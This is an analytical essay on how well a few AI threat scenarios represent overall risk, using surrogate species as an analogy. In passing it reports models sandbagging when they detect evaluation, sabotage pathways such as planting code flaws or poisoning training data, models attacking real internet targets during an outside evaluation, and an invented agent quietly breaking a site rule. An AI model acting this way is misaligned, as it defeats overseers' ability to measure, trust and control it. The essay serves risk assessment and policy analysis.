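# How well a few threat scenarios represent the full range of AI risk

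## What threat scenarios and surrogate species are supposed to represent

A threat scenario is a specific account of how an artificial intelligence (AI) system could lead to harm, covering who or what acts, the steps involved and the result. Before releasing an advanced AI model, developers test it against a few scenarios, mainly help with biological weapons, cyberattack, automated AI research and loss of human control. These are the headline scenarios. But whoever decides on the release has to judge the model's overall risk, including dangers that no test covered.

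Conservation biologists work under the same constraint. Canada alone has about 80,000 described species, excluding bacteria and viruses, according to *Model-based indicators for co-clustered environments and species communities* (2025). Nobody can survey all of them or learn what each one needs, so biologists count or protect a few species, called surrogates, as stand-ins for the rest. The target set is everything the surrogates are meant to represent, which is all the species of a region or, in the AI case, all the risks of a model.

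There are many AI risks, though they are harder to count than species. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose AI models, lists 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 features of a model's configuration or setting as possible sources of large-scale risk, and treats all three lists as incomplete. Taking one item from each gives 1,820 combinations. The Code also suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and at that rate one team evaluating the combinations one after another would need about 140 years. This estimate is crude, because many of the combinations would be meaningless and many real risks would still be missing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that when a model can be used in a very large set of situations, its developers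 typically cannot anticipate and test every use.

### Scenarios, tests and thresholds

In a low-stakes example of a threat scenario, a ticket reseller uses an AI agent (a model that can use tools such as a web browser and carry out tasks with little supervision) to buy tickets on a concert hall's website. The agent opens several hundred accounts and buys most of the good seats in ten minutes, and the reseller lists them at three times the price. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI agents, similarly specifies a threat by the actor, its goals and capabilities, and the assets under protection, but its actor is the AI agent itself rather than a person misusing it.

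A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something that would make the scenario possible. Here an evaluator might build a dummy box office and count the seats the agent secures in ten minutes. The count alone proves little, because resellers already have automated scripts. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, treats a capability as dangerous only when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. The evaluation should therefore measure what the model adds to the tools an actor already has. The same agent adds far more for a teenager with a laptop than for a reseller whose good script and stock of fake accounts already make the harm nearly feasible.

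A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has committed to take some action. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, describes the usual form as an "if-then commitment", in which a developer whose model reaches the threshold takes a step such as improving its security or pausing the training of more powerful models. The ticket agent's developer might commit to capping the agent's purchases before release if it can buy fifty seats in ten minutes. But the developer chooses only the threshold, not where Musheno's gate stands, so it may set the threshold at fifty seats and later discover that thirty were enough to spoil the sale.

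All of this concerns capability, which is what a model is able to do. Propensity is what it tends to do. Suppose a customer asks the agent for two seats, but the concert hall allows only one per account. The agent might report the problem, or it might quietly open a second account. An agent able to buy fifty seats might never break the rule unasked, while a less capable one might break it every time. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed dangerous-capability evaluations to test capability and "alignment evaluations" to test propensity. The explainer on the EU Code from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gives a milder example of a propensity, a model's tendency to hallucinate, or present false information as fact.

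An evaluation suite is the set of tests that evaluators use to judge a model's risk. A suite for the shopping agent might contain the dummy box office, a test of whether the agent can write convincing fake hotel reviews, and a test of whether it follows a website's rules when they hinder its task.

Judging a model from the results of such a suite takes two inferences, which are easily confused. The first goes from a test to the scenario behind it, such as from the dummy box office to a real one. Another CSET explainer points out that many safety measurements are proxies for the risk itself, since nobody carries out a biological attack to see whether a model helps. The Code calls the soundness of this step external validity, and Bengio and colleagues report an "evaluation gap" here because benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world risk.

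The other inference goes from the scenarios in the suite to those outside it, such as from tickets and hotel reviews to, say, forged school reports. Better external validity doesn't strengthen this inference, because evaluators could know exactly how an agent would perform at every real box office and still know nothing about how it would perform at forging school reports. Conservation biologists make the same kind of inference when they use one species to represent others.

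### Five kinds of surrogate species

*The usefulness of surrogates in biodiversity conservation* (Tälle, Ranius and Öckinger, 2023) distinguishes five common kinds of surrogate. An indicator species is one whose presence or abundance biologists take as a sign of something they have not measured. For example, surveyors use *Lobaria pulmonaria*, a lichen that grows on other plants, to identify forest of high conservation value.

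An umbrella species has large needs, often for space. Conservationists protect land for the tiger on the assumption that this will also preserve habitat for the other species within its large home range. A flagship species attracts interest and money. WWF uses the giant panda to raise funds for the habitat of pandas and other species.

A keystone species affects its surroundings out of proportion to its numbers. Eurasian beavers create and maintain habitats that support a variety of plants and animals, so conserving the beavers should help conserve the rest. Finally, biologists sometimes count larger groups, such as genera or families, instead of species. A surveyor of bryophytes (mosses and their relatives) can record genera, which is quicker than identifying every species, and assume that a site rich in genera is also rich in species.

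In practice, the kinds of surrogate species overlap. Tälle and colleagues note that writers sometimes use the labels interchangeably, and that a flagship often has to serve as an umbrella too. For example, donors give money for the panda, and conservationists then expect its reserve to protect the other species there. But evidence that a species works in one role isn't evidence that it works in the other. Even if a panda poster raises millions, finding out whether the reserve's salamanders are doing well takes a field survey.

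### What each claim asserts and how to test it

The indicator claim is that the result for the surrogate is a guide to the state of the rest. To test it for the lichen, biologists would visit many forests, record the lichen and the other species separately, and check whether the two sets of records correlate. They often skip this step. *Model-based indicators for co-clustered environments and species communities* describes a common practice of picking indicator species ad hoc, without quantitative proof of their value.

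For AI, the indicator claim is that a model with low results on the headline scenarios poses low risk elsewhere. Narrower versions of this claim are common. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) often rely on the premise that a model likely cannot cause harm with a capability it does not demonstrate in evaluations. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, observes that developers implicitly rely on low benchmark scores to justify safety. By this reasoning, a model that fails a biology quiz is unlikely to help anyone build a bioweapon.

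Both arguments apply only within a single danger. The same is true of a provision of the EU Code that lets a developer classify a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one with regard to a given risk and skip external evaluation of that risk. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on a set of light-weight benchmarks, so these benchmarks partly replace the external evaluation. The full indicator claim is much broader, because it uses the biology quiz to indicate the risk of manipulation, fraud and everything else. Testing it would require many models, each scored on a headline danger and on dangers that are not on the list.

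The umbrella claim is that protecting one species also protects others. To show that protecting tigers protects frogs, biologists need evidence that the frogs live on the land set aside for tigers, or need the same things, and that they fare better because that land is protected. A correlation between tigers and frogs across the map is not enough. In AI, the claim is that safeguards against the headline scenarios also protect against others. How plausible this is depends on the safeguard. Strong security around the files that contain a model keeps thieves out whatever they plan to do with it, but a filter that blocks questions about pathogens does nothing to stop ticket reselling. The direct test is to measure a harm the safeguard was not designed to prevent, with the safeguard on and off.

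This claim has recently become more important. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological weapons. Such a developer can no longer justify release by citing a low result on a capability test. The case for release now depends on the safeguards, so it is important to know how far they extend beyond biology.

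A flagship species is supposed to attract attention and money that also benefit the rest of the target set. It needs no ecological link to the other species, because fundraisers choose it to appeal to an audience. Testing the claim means tracing donations to work on other species, and then to some improvement in how those species are doing. The AI version of the claim is that public concern about bioweapons or runaway AI brings in money for safety work of wider use. Budgets, hiring and published research would show whether it does, provided someone also asks where the money would have gone otherwise. That question matters because, in conservation, a popular flagship can draw funds away from less popular species that are in more danger.

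The two remaining kinds of surrogate have looser counterparts. A keystone species is defined by what happens to everything else when it disappears. Automated AI research is somewhat like a keystone because a model that could do it might build further systems with dangerous capabilities of their own, a possibility Shevlane and colleagues include in their list of dangers. Counting genera resembles sorting risks into families and testing one or two members of each. That works only if the members of a family resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. Biologists have evolutionary reasons to expect this of a genus, but nobody has comparable reasons to expect it of a category in an AI policy document.

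### Correlation and variance explained

Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It runs from −1, where all the points lie on a falling line, through 0, where there is no straight-line relation, to 1, where all the points lie on a rising line. The square of the correlation is the variance explained, which is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. An example with five invented woods follows.

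| Wood | Lichen species | Beetle species | Beetle species predicted from lichens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 40 | 30 |
| B | 4 | 30 | 35 |
| C | 6 | 20 | 40 |
| D | 8 | 60 | 45 |
| E | 10 | 50 | 50 |

The five woods have 40 beetle species on average. Someone who didn't know the lichen counts would do best to guess 40 for every wood, and the squared errors would add up to 1,000. The best straight line through the data adds 2.5 beetle species for each extra lichen species. Its predictions are in the last column, and their squared errors add up to 750. Knowing the lichen counts removes a quarter of the squared error, so the variance explained is 25%, and the correlation is its square root, 0.5.

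A correlation of 0.5 sounds stronger than 25% of variation explained, but the two are equivalent. Whether the lichens are a good enough guide depends on the decision. If a planner could afford to protect two woods and had only the lichens to go by, they would choose D and E, which are the two richest in beetles. With money for three, they would add C, which has the fewest beetles, and leave out A, which has twice as many. In real field studies, indicator species generally explain less of the variation than the lichens do in this invented example.

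The arithmetic is the same if the woods are AI models, the lichens are scores on a cyberattack test and the beetles are scores on a manipulation test. Wood A is then the worrying case, because it has the lowest score on the test that evaluators ran but more of the other ability than that score would predict.

A correlation found across many woods at one moment also may not hold when conditions change. Caro, Eadie and Sih (2005) question using a substitute species' response to a disturbance to predict how an endangered population will respond. Among other things, the two would have to undergo corresponding levels of disturbance, which they probably do not in most circumstances. AI models also change, through further training or access to new tools, and two scores that used to move together may stop doing so.

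### How far the analogy goes

The comparison between surrogate species and threat scenarios is an analogy that helps to frame questions. No common mechanism links the two, so a weak correlation among beetles, for example, is not evidence about AI. The analogy appears to be unpublished elsewhere. The closest published idea is Burden's (2024) proposal, in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, that AI evaluators take inspiration from the cognitive sciences, which have long assessed intelligence across diverse species, though as test subjects rather than as stand-ins for one another. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) turns to safety engineering for the same purpose. Ecologists also borrow from other fields. Tälle and colleagues draw on a 2015 paper by Barton and others that takes lessons about surrogates from clinical medicine, where a doctor may track a patient's blood pressure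 as a stand-in for the stroke that treatment is meant to prevent.

A threat scenario is a less reliable stand-in than a surrogate species for several reasons. With enough time and entomologists, someone could check how well a species represents the beetles in a wood by counting them, but nobody can take a complete count of a model's risks. Risks also have no natural units, so one analyst might treat online fraud as a single scenario while another divides it into a dozen. Model tests cannot assess some risks at all. Shevlane and colleagues left "structural" risks out of their proposal because these depend so heavily on social, political and economic forces outside the model.

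A lichen survey also reassures by finding the lichen, whereas an AI evaluation reassures by finding no dangerous ability, which may only mean that the evaluator did not look hard enough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes this point about testing in general, noting that the worst behaviour evaluators uncover is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. Lichens also do not react to being surveyed, but some models can detect that they are being evaluated and perform below their ability, and a person with bad intentions can read which scenarios a developer tests and pick another.

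AI evaluators can run the same model thousands of times, with and without a safeguard, on tests its developer never used. This gives them one advantage over ecologists, who have mostly had to infer the value of a surrogate from scattered field surveys of places that differ in many other ways.

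## How AI developers choose the threat scenarios they test

AI developers publish their main threat scenarios in safety frameworks, documents that list the dangers a company tests for and the steps it will take if a model becomes capable of causing them. Companies choose these dangers based mainly on how much harm they could do, and partly on how well anyone can test for them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has explained its choice at some length.

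### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assesses all the company's models together, including those that only its staff use, against four kinds of catastrophe. Two involve chemical or biological weapons. In the "non-novel" kind, individuals or small groups with limited resources use a model to obtain one. In the "novel" kind, a better-resourced team, perhaps with experts, uses a model to make one that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The third is sabotage, in which a model with broad access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research, and makes a later catastrophe more likely. The fourth is automated research and development (R&D), which could upset the balance of power between countries, or lead directly to catastrophe if the models doing the research have dangerous goals.

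Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty, and the other three "very low", in two cases adding "but not negligible".

In an appendix, the company mentions its work on other concerns, including child safety, self-harm, job losses, cyberattacks and models that flatter their users. But for its safety framework, it argues that concentrating on a few risks is a better way to develop robust safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin". It adds that the resulting safeguards and analyses are "often partially generalizable".

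The claim that safeguards against one danger often generalise partially to others is cautious. A safeguard that covers a tenth of another danger would count as generalising partially, and "often" allows for safeguards that don't generalise at all. The appendix gives no figures for "often" or "partially", so the claim is hard to dispute and hard to use.

Anthropic gives four criteria for choosing threats. The main one is that a threat combines high potential damage with high likelihood. The company relates this to expected damage, the probability of each harm multiplied by its size, added up over all the harms. It sometimes makes rough estimates of this figure and sometimes reasons informally about which threats would score highly. Another criterion is that AI must clearly add to the risk from other technologies, which would exclude, say, a poisoning that anyone could plan from a library book.

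Anthropic also gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. Other factors it considers include how hard it would be to get early warning of a threat and respond in time, and whether work on one threat would help with "other priority threat models".

This last factor comes closest to testing whether the list represents risks outside it, but it covers only threats that are already priorities. It is also relevant only to the umbrella claim. Learning to catch sabotage might well help Anthropic catch other misbehaviour, but nobody could tell from a low sabotage rating how much other misbehaviour there is.

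Anthropic applies these criteria in the chapter on sabotage. It prioritizes sabotage partly because working on it provides early experience with problems that other threats will raise, and partly because of the expected damage. A scenario can rank near the top on expected damage even if the model hurts nobody directly. Anthropic reasons that if sabotage by AI made a global catastrophe 50% more likely, it would carry about half the expected harm of the catastrophe itself.

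### What Anthropic had changed by August 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the rules for these assessments. The company revised it four times between April and July, and the changes to the threat scenarios mostly made existing ones more specific. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, keeps all four categories and still has no threshold for cyberattacks.

A model now reaches the threshold for novel weapons if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise have required one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. The threshold for automated R&D is reached if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. In July Anthropic clarified that a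 steady pace does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools.

Sharper definitions make a threshold easier to apply, but they also leave more outside it, so a developer can list a category of risk and still miss one of the main routes to it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi accepts the replacement of experts as a reasonable main scenario for novel weapons, but worries about Anthropic looking only at that path. METR (2026) also reviewed the February report's argument on automated R&D, and thought it missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

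Earlier revisions changed the list of threats. In October 2024 Anthropic added AI R&D. It also downgraded autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps running without human help, from a threshold to a checkpoint that prompts more evaluation. It had decided that this ability, at the levels it first considered, did not call for stronger safeguards. In 2025 its weapons thresholds still included radiological and nuclear weapons, but the 2026 thresholds cover only chemical and biological ones.

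The policy also requires each Risk Report to document the criteria for choosing threats, so outsiders can now dispute those criteria. But Anthropic can meet the requirement by giving a reason for each threat on the list, without any evidence that those threats represent the risks left off it.

### The lists of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets five criteria for what it calls tracked categories. The capability must have a plausible path to severe harm, and evaluators must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must be instantaneous or irremediable, so that it is too late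 to put right by the time anyone notices.

Three dangers met OpenAI's five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI put five more into "research categories", for abilities that could cause severe harm but did not yet meet the criteria. These were long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, the undermining of safeguards, nuclear and radiological weapons, and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 contains a wider list, but the five criteria come from an earlier document.

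OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk category in its first framework, of December 2023. It removed the category in April 2025 and said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Five months later, Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation, with its own threshold, to version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework. DeepMind chooses its thresholds by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then the minimum abilities a model would need to take them.

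The EU Code of Practice requires every company that signs its safety chapter to assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Danger | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | EU Code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Tracked | Listed | Named |
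| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Not listed | Research category | Listed | Named |
| Cyberattack | Not listed | Tracked | Listed | Named |
| Automated AI research | Listed | Tracked | Listed | Not named as a separate risk |
| Sabotage or loss of control | Listed | Research categories | Listed, with an exploratory approach | Named |
| Manipulation | Not listed | Removed | Listed | Named |

A company may still address a danger marked "not listed". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the Code, so Anthropic has to assess cyberattack and manipulation for European regulators whatever its own policy covers. It uses separate documents to handle legal requirements that go beyond the policy.

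Only chemical and biological weapons are firmly on all four lists. Even that agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lists are not independent. Anthropic (2026) writes that it meant its policy as an example that might inspire other developers, and developers and regulators read one another's documents. The disagreement over manipulation is more informative, because two companies looking for severe harms from similar models made opposite decisions about it within half a year.

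### What the criteria select for

All four lists favour harms that are severe and can be tested for, though only OpenAI makes testability a formal criterion. Anthropic's policy names energy, robotics and weapons development among the fields in which automated research could be dangerous, but for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because it considers that field "more tractable to assess".

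Anthropic chose this danger partly because it was easy to measure, but that advantage can be temporary. By August the company was testing Model 2, a more capable model that it kept for internal use. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability.

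Developers have good reasons to prefer testing for severe and measurable dangers, since a test is of little use if the danger is trivial or the test does not work. But dangers chosen this way will differ systematically from those left out, so they give a distorted picture of the full range of risks. Harms that build up slowly, or that depend on how millions of people use a model, tend to meet neither criterion.

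The misuse that Anthropic sees in practice is a rough check on the four categories. In its September 2026 threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) sorts the misuse it disrupted into seven areas: cyberattack, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Only biological misuse clearly matches one of the four categories. The comparison is a little unfair, because there is no reason to expect frequent harms to be the catastrophic ones, and sabotage by a model isn't misuse by a person. Still, the four ratings give little idea of how people actually misuse the models.

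Neither the developers' criteria nor the EU's list of four addresses whether the chosen dangers predict the others. The Code comes nearest, because it requires companies to look for further large-scale risks to things like public health, safety and fundamental rights. But after this search, companies don't have to show that the risks they assess in depth are a guide to the ones they set aside.

Anthropic has claimed that the threat scenarios it examines are representative, but only within a single category of risk. *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) examines six pathways by which a model might commit sabotage, such as planting hidden flaws in code or poisoning the training data of later models. The company calls these pathways "sufficiently representative of the risks we intend this report to cover". *Risk Report* (August 2026) returns to a longer list of eight pathways and includes "Threat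 modeling is sufficient" among the numbered claims in its argument.

thezvi disputes that claim. He thinks the eight pathways are a decent list of things that could go wrong, but that ruling them out doesn't rule out everything else. They would be good evidence only if they worked like a "held out test set", meaning that Anthropic had designed its defences without thinking about those eight in particular. Suppose a homeowner lists eight ways into the house and fits a lock to each. The fact that all eight are now locked says little about a ninth. If the locks had gone in before anyone wrote the list, and still blocked all eight, the homeowner would have some reason to trust them against a route nobody had thought of.

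This is a fair objection to using the list as evidence about pathways it leaves out, but a weaker objection to making the list, because a developer that refused to plan for the dangers it could foresee would be less safe.

### The argument from expected harm

A short list of threat scenarios may not need to represent the other risks if it already accounts for most of the expected harm. Suppose a model poses 20 risks. The worst is an engineered pandemic that would kill 10 million people. The developer puts its chance at 1 in 1,000 per year, or 10,000 expected deaths a year. The other 19 risks, which include hacked hospitals and bad medical advice, average 100 expected deaths a year each, or 1,900 in total.

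The pandemic is one of 20 risks but accounts for 84% of the expected deaths. A developer with one team of evaluators should therefore assign them to the pandemic, even though that leaves the other 19 risks untested. This reasoning is the best defence of headline scenarios, and Anthropic's first criterion amounts to a version of it.

The defence depends heavily on the estimate for the pandemic. Changing that probability and nothing else gives the following results.

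| Yearly chance of the pandemic | Expected deaths from the pandemic | Expected deaths from the other 19 risks | Pandemic's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 1,900 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,900 | 84% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,900 | 34% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |

If the developer's estimate for the pandemic is ten times too high, the test covers about a third of the expected harm. If it is a hundred times too high, the pandemic is only an average risk in the set. Errors of this size are quite possible because there is no record of AI-assisted pandemics on which to base an estimate. The estimates for the other 19 risks may also be wrong, and a developer is less likely to find out if it never tests them.

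In August, Anthropic corrected its February rating of the risk from non-novel weapons, changing it from "very low" to "low", as thezvi points out. A security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), links the correction to a fault Anthropic discovered after February. For eleven months, filters meant to block dangerous biology requests had been off for all traffic from outside contractors who give feedback on its models. Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse, but the February rating had relied partly on those filters. Because the ratings are words rather than numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the correction was by a factor of two or twenty.

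The defence has another weakness, even if every estimate is right. A reassuring test result removes the reason for judging the model by that test. Suppose the evaluators find that the model adds very little to what a weapon-maker could already do, and the developer lowers its estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. This moves the developer from the second row of the table to the last, where the 19 untested risks make up 95% of the expected deaths.

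If evaluators find that the model would greatly help someone cause a pandemic, the developer knows enough to withhold it, whatever the other risks are. So the argument from expected harm supports using a short list to decide where to look first and to stop dangerous releases. It gives much less support to releasing a model because tests of the listed scenarios found no danger, since the other 1,900 expected deaths come from risks outside the list and have not changed.

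### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, about six weeks after adopting the third version of its policy, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the think tank IAPS, describes it as Anthropic's most cyber-capable model up to then, with significant advances in finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. To reduce the risks of broad access, Anthropic limited the model to a few major technology companies through a programme called Project Glasswing. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) explains that the programme was for defensive use in critical software, and that she expected models like Mythos to shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation.

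The four categories in the February report did not include cyberattacks. The *Alignment Risk Update* that Anthropic published on the day of the announcement confirms the limited release and describes the model as very capable at cybersecurity tasks. But it covers sabotage and excludes intentional misuse, so it treats hacking skill mainly as something that helps the model work around restrictions. Anthropic rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Someone who had seen only the ratings for the four categories would have had no reason to expect the company to withhold its next major model from general release.

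The danger that decided the Mythos Preview release was missing from Anthropic's list of priority dangers. This wasn't quite a failed prediction, because the February ratings were mostly for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic says the step up from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than the steps between earlier releases.

Cyberattacks are common, but none has done damage on the scale of a pandemic. They therefore rank lower on both estimated expected harm and comparison with history, which may explain their exclusion. thezvi says he understands the argument that cyberattack is not catastrophic enough on its own, but he finds its exclusion odd and thinks Anthropic needs to deal with it in practice.

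In practice, Anthropic tests its models for more than the four categories, and it held Mythos Preview back although no threshold in its policy required it to. Five days before the announcement, it had clarified in version 3.1 of the policy that it could pause development or take similar measures even where the policy did not require them. This counts in Anthropic's favour and is a reason not to treat the four categories as a full account of how the company makes decisions. But the decision to hold the model back depended on the judgement of the people in charge at the time, which outsiders cannot check in advance as they can a published threshold.

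Cyberattack still influences decisions, although it has not been added to the list. Anthropic's August report has no chapter on it, but the blog review *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* identifies it as the largest single cause of change in the report. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" mainly because its models attacked real targets on the internet during an outside evaluation. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named cyberattack alongside biological weapons and loss of control in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). At the end of that month, Anthropic delayed another model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking, as reported in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

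OpenAI made a similar decision through its formal framework. Axios reported that the company slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Both companies noticed the problem, but only OpenAI already had a category for cyberattack.

Cyberattack was an easy danger to notice because three other lists already included it and evaluators can measure it by giving a model vulnerable software and counting the systems it breaks into. Manipulation, like cyberattack, is missing from Anthropic's four categories, but it has no equally simple measure. If a model had made a similar leap in manipulation, its developer might have put it on sale without hesitation.

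## A test of umbrella and flagship species against random choice

A short list of threat scenarios can represent a danger it leaves out, just as a reserve planned for pumas may also protect toads. But most lists will represent something, so it is more useful to ask whether a list does better than an alternative. *Umbrellas and flagships* (Andelman and Fagan, 2000) compared the kinds of surrogate species conservationists favour with species picked at random, and found that the favoured species did not do significantly better.

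By then the umbrella idea was almost twenty years old. Roberge (2006), in *Umbrella Species as a Conservation Planning Tool*, traces the term to Frankel and Soulé, who suggested in 1981 that measures aimed at the largest species could also protect species that live at higher densities. The number of papers mentioning umbrella species grew through the 1990s and reached 20 in 2005, but most did not test the idea. Roberge and Angelstam (2004), in *Usefulness of the umbrella species concept*, reviewed 110 works that discussed it and found only 18 that evaluated it with data. Meanwhile, conservationists were using it to plan reserves, and money spent on land for a surrogate that shelters few other species can't be spent on better land.

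### The databases and the schemes

Andelman and Fagan used three databases, which covered the coastal sage scrub of southern California, the Columbia Plateau in the north-western United States, and the whole continental United States. The areas differ greatly in size, so a result that holds in all three is unlikely to depend on scale.

Each database recorded where each "species of concern" occurred. These are species that conservationists worry about, usually because they are rare or declining. The records show only that a species is present in a place, not how many individuals live there or whether they breed.

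The schemes tested included big carnivores, wide-ranging species, charismatic species and keystone species. The first two are typical umbrella species, and charismatic species are the usual flagships. Andelman and Fagan asked how many species each scheme could protect and at what cost, then compared it with a similar number of species drawn at random from the same database.

### How a random baseline works

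A random baseline is the result that a randomly chosen set of surrogates of the same size would have achieved. The following invented example has six sites, A to F, and seven species. The planner chooses one species as the surrogate, protects every site where it lives, and counts how many of the other six species live in at least one of those sites. The planner also counts the protected sites, since using fewer is better.

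| Surrogate | Sites where it lives | Cost in sites | Other species covered (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puma | A, B, C, D | 4 | 4 |
| Owl | A, B, E | 3 | 5 |
| Vole | A, D, F | 3 | 4 |
| Toad | B, F | 2 | 4 |
| Lizard | C, E | 2 | 3 |
| Butterfly | E | 1 | 2 |
| Lily | F | 1 | 2 |

A reserve planned around the puma covers four of the other six species. The owl covers more, and the vole and the toad cover as many, all with less land. A planner who picked one of the other six species at random would therefore have an even chance of doing at least as well as with the puma. On average, those six species cover 3.3 others and need two sites, while the puma needs four sites.

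The cost column matters because a planner can raise coverage simply by protecting more sites. A species that lived at all six sites would cover everything, but only because the planner would have to protect all six.

Real schemes contain several surrogates, so each random set must have the same number of species as the scheme, because larger sets usually cover more. There are usually too many possible sets to list (a database of 100 species contains about 75 million sets of five), so a researcher would have a computer draw perhaps a thousand at random and record the coverage of each. By the usual convention, a scheme is significantly better than random if its coverage exceeds that of at least 95% of the draws.

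### What the study found

None of the schemes did significantly better than randomly chosen species in any of the three databases. Andelman and Fagan concluded that umbrella and flagship species may be of limited use as surrogates for a region's biodiversity, although some may have "considerable publicity value". The study tested whether flagship species also work as umbrellas, but not whether they attract public support.

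A scheme can cover many species and still fail this test, as the puma did in the example. Coverage depends on how species are spread across the map as well as on the choice of surrogate. Where many species live in the same places, almost any surrogate will lead a planner to places that hold many others. The planner then credits the carnivore with coverage that a randomly chosen species would also have achieved.

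However, "not significantly better" is a weaker finding than "no better". Small sets vary a lot in what they cover, so a modest advantage is hard to distinguish from luck. In the invented example, even the owl, which covers more than any other species, could not pass the test, because a random draw from the seven names has a one in seven chance of picking it. Some of the real schemes may also have had a small advantage that the comparison could not detect. A large advantage is less likely, since the comparison would have had to miss it in three databases.

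### Random species and random land

Beating a randomly chosen species is also harder than it first appears, because such a species is already a fairly good guide to where others live. Suppose a valley has 90 species, a hilltop of the same size has ten different ones, and a planner can protect only one of the two places. Choosing the place by coin toss would protect 50 species on average. Picking one of the 100 species at random and protecting its home would protect 82 on average (0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 10), because the species would come from the valley nine times in ten. A perfect surrogate would lead the planner to the valley every time and protect 90.

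The perfect surrogate therefore covers 40 more species than randomly chosen land, but only eight more than a randomly chosen species. When each species lives at a single site, the expected coverage from a random species is the average number of species per site plus the variance of that number divided by the average, which here is 50 + 1,600/50, or 82. For a given average, this coverage rises as species are spread more unevenly across sites.

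So the study is evidence against preferring carnivores or charismatic animals to other species of concern. But it did not compare reserves chosen for surrogate species with reserves placed at random, so it does not show that using surrogates is no better than choosing at random. The US Fish and Wildlife Service's *Technical Reference on Using Surrogate Species for Landscape Conservation* (2015) cites several papers that argue for this comparison, and adds that researchers have rarely made it.

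An agency that has already decided to plan around a few species needs to know whether the species it favours are better than the alternatives, while an agency still deciding whether to use surrogates at all needs the comparison with randomly chosen land.

### Presence and survival

The US Fish and Wildlife Service notes that most tests of surrogates for landscape design use data on where species live, although whether species persist matters more for this task. A species present in a reserve today may be gone in twenty years. Roberge and Angelstam reviewed 18 evaluations, and only two directly tested whether measures taken for the umbrella species protected the others. They recommended that future tests include population viability, data from many years and comparisons with other ways of managing the land.

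This limitation could make large animals look less useful than they are. In the table above, the puma's reserve contains the vole at two sites and the owl's reserve contains it at only one. Both reserves count as covering the vole, but a single fire could wipe it out in the owl's reserve. Wide-ranging species might therefore do better in a study of survival, though perhaps only because their reserves are bigger. A fair test would give the randomly chosen species the same amount of land.

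Another limit on the result is that the random sets came only from experts' lists of species of concern, not from everything that lives in a region. An obscure but common beetle might have made a much worse surrogate. The counts also give no direct evidence about the many insects and fungi that were never listed.

### Later replies

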